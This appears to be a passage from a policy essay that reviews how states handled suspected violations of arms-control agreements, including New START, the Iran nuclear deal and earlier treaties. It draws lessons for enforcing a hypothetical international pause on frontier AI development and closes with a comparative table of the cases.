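New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year. Both stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States announced an inspection in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection the next day, and in November it called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes how the dispute continued.

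These violations were obvious because Russia had openly refused inspections. The two governments disagreed about whether it was entitled to refuse. Russia said that visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States, which Washington denied. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation. On February 21 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though his government promised to keep to the limits on weapons. Russia accused the United States of a material breach and cited American hostility over Ukraine. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid.

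The United States did not suspend the treaty in return. In March it withheld the twice-yearly data it owed Russia on its forces, and in June it stopped sending day-to-day notifications about its missiles and bombers. Officials called these countermeasures proportionate and reversible and said they were meant to bring Russia back into compliance. In May, the United States still published its overall force numbers for the sake of transparency.

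This was close to what the law of countermeasures requires, but Russia never resumed inspections. Acton had identified the difficulty in 2014, when some Americans wanted to respond to the INF violation by cutting back New START. He wrote that Russian analysts could follow American nuclear forces by reading American newspapers, while the Russian press revealed much less. Withholding data was therefore a weak penalty, as any response in kind is when the other side has less use for what it loses.

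Monitoring also got worse. In early 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit and might have gone slightly over it for part of 2024, though it saw no large buildup. The treaty had already received the one extension it allowed, and it expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor. The mild response may have helped the limits survive for the treaty's last three years, but Russia had other reasons to keep to them, including the cost of a larger arsenal during a war.

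Losing inspections would hurt an AI pause more than a nuclear arms treaty, because satellites can count missile silos fairly well without anyone's permission but can't show what a data center is computing. If China shut out American inspectors and the United States shut out Chinese ones in return, each would soon know little more about the other than it did before the pause.

### The Iran nuclear deal

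In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Among other limits, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suitable for power plants but far below the 90% or so that weapons usually need, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. President Trump argued that the deal was too weak and expired too soon, and he restored American sanctions in full. This was the maximum response, and no detected violation had triggered it.

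Iran kept to the limits for another year. In May 2019 it announced that it would drop its commitments step by step, with 60 days between steps, unless the remaining partners made up for the lost oil sales and banking links. In July it exceeded the limit on its stockpile and then enriched to about 4.5%. In November it began enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and in January 2020 it gave up the limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran said that the steps were reversible and that the deal allowed them as a response.

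Iran planned its steps carefully, gave warnings, and said what would make it reverse them, but the Europeans couldn't deliver what it demanded because their banks and companies feared American penalties. Iran then took bigger steps, enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, after sabotage at its main enrichment plant, which it blamed on Israel. It could dilute the uranium again, but its engineers kept what they had learned about better centrifuges. The time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb fell from about a year under the deal to a week or two.

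The other partners in the Iran nuclear deal had a powerful response called snapback. Any of them could notify the UN Security Council of serious violations. All the earlier UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The designers wanted to prevent Russia or China from protecting Iran. But a partner could not use snapback to restore only some of the sanctions in response to a smaller violation.

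Britain, France and Germany were therefore reluctant to use snapback. They feared that it would end what remained of the deal and perhaps drive Iran out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In January 2020 they started the deal's own dispute procedure but didn't take the case to the Security Council. The United States tried to trigger snapback that August, and nearly all the other Council members replied that it had given up the right by leaving the deal. For five years the Europeans mostly protested while Iran raised its uranium enrichment from 4.5% to 60%. The threat of snapback may have kept Iran from going to 90%, but there is no way to tell.

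The three European governments eventually triggered snapback on August 28, 2025, because the right to do so would lapse on October 18. In June, Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran had cut off cooperation with the inspectors. By the inspectors' estimate, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The Europeans offered to delay snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran signed an arrangement on inspections in September, but the Europeans found it insufficient, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

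The veto-proof design allowed the sanctions to be formally imposed, but it couldn't make Russia and China, two of the most important countries, apply them. Both refused to recognize the sanctions, as did Iran. In November, after the inspectors' governing board passed a critical resolution, Iran declared the September arrangement void, and the inspectors still didn't know where all the uranium was.

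Governments spent six years deciding whether to start snapback, which then took only 30 days. An AI treaty with a single, very large penalty could easily have the same problem, and a shorter procedure wouldn't solve it. Negotiators would need to include smaller penalties that a government would be willing to use against the first violation.

### Downs and Rocke on responding under uncertainty

*Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), by the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke, examines rivals that try to influence each other's weapons programs through what they build, without a formal treaty. Because each is unsure what the other wants and sees the other's arsenal imperfectly, reciprocity is less dependable than in Axelrod's tournaments. Krasnoyarsk shows how much can remain uncertain even when the evidence of a violation is good.

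Their later book, *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), adds uncertainty about domestic politics. It deals mainly with trade agreements, which governments sign without knowing how hard industries will later press them for protection. Downs and Rocke argue that the best penalty is high enough to secure compliance most of the time but low enough that a government under extreme pressure can break the rules, accept the penalty and return to the agreement. On this view, weak enforcement can be a sensible part of an agreement's design.

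In the running example, suppose an election campaign raises the gain from one quarter of cheating from 2 points to 8. The expected penalty is about 2 points under a suspension lasting three quarters and about 5 under grim trigger, so the government cheats under either rule. If an alarm follows, the pause can resume only under the suspension.

The argument applies only partly to AI. A government can later undo the damage done by a tariff, but it may not be able to undo the damage done by a trained model. Downs and Rocke themselves gave a reason for caution in a 1996 article with Peter Barsoom, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They pointed out that states often comply without much enforcement because the agreement requires little they wouldn't have done anyway. When an agreement requires a real sacrifice, states have more to gain by cheating, so the penalties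 need to be stronger. A pause in frontier AI would require an unusually large sacrifice, so the mild responses that preserved some arms treaties might be too weak for it.

Statistical evidence is scarce, and the closest comes from wartime. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow analyzed how warring states in the twentieth century treated rules on matters such as prisoners and poison gas. Each side's conduct tended to follow the other's, and the connection was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. This suggests that a written agreement makes reciprocity work better, perhaps because it clarifies what counts as a violation. But enemies at war have few other ways to enforce a rule, and two armies may both behave badly simply because the war is brutal.

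### How far the cases can guide a pause

Five disputes are too few to establish which rule is best, and governments didn't choose their responses at random. They tend to respond mildly when they still value an agreement and to leave when they have tired of it. The ABM Treaty may have outlived the radar dispute because both sides wanted to keep it, rather than because Washington was patient. Harsh responses look worse than they are for the same reason, since the INF Treaty and the Iran deal were already in trouble when the United States withdrew.

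The cases are even less informative about false alarms. Japan, the Soviet Union, Russia and eventually Iran had all done more or less what their accusers said. False alarms that are cleared up in time, like the Kara Sea tremor and the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, are less well remembered. The cases also leave out violations that nobody noticed.

The cases do suggest, I think fairly strongly, that a response works only if it threatens something the violator wants. Moscow wanted a strategic arms treaty in 1989 and gave up the radar to get it. It had little use for the INF Treaty in 2019 or for American data in 2023, and Iran had already lost most of its sanctions relief when the Europeans threatened to take away the rest. A threat to resume AI development would likewise deter a government that prefers the pause to a race, but not one that expects to win the race.

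The biggest difference between these cases and an AI pause is the pace. In Gan's model, a secret AI program needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but less than six months once the pause has lasted two years. The 1936 signatories would have met the 12-month deadline, as would the United States with its first countermeasure under New START. The disputes over the radar, the INF Treaty and Iran each took five years or more.

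| Case | Suspicion | Evidence | Response | Time taken | What became of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1938 | Japan, an outsider, was building battleships above 35,000 tons | Attachés' reports and Japan's silence; right, but the estimates were too low | The signatories raised their own limit to 45,000 tons | Under 5 months from question to new limit | It lasted until the war in 1939 |
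| ABM Treaty, 1983–1990 | A Soviet radar stood in a forbidden place | Clear about the location, unclear about the purpose | Protests, and no new strategic arms treaty until the radar was gone | About 6 years from discovery to admission | The Soviet Union removed the radar, and the treaty lasted until 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 2014–2019 | Russia had tested a banned cruise missile | Apparently strong, but largely secret until 2018 | Talks, minor sanctions, then withdrawal | 5 years from accusation to exit | It ended, and both sides were free to build the missiles |
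| New START, 2022–2026 | Russia was refusing inspections and meetings | Russia's open refusal | The United States withheld data and notifications | About 7 months from refusal to the first countermeasure | Inspections never resumed, and it expired in 2026 |
| Iran deal, US exit in 2018 | The deal was too weak | Inspectors reported that Iran was complying | Withdrawal and full American sanctions | Immediate | Iran complied for another year, then broke the limits in steps |
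| Iran deal, snapback in 2025 | Iran was enriching far above the limits | Inspectors' measurements | All earlier UN sanctions at once | About 6 years from the first breach | It ended, and inspectors could not account for the uranium |
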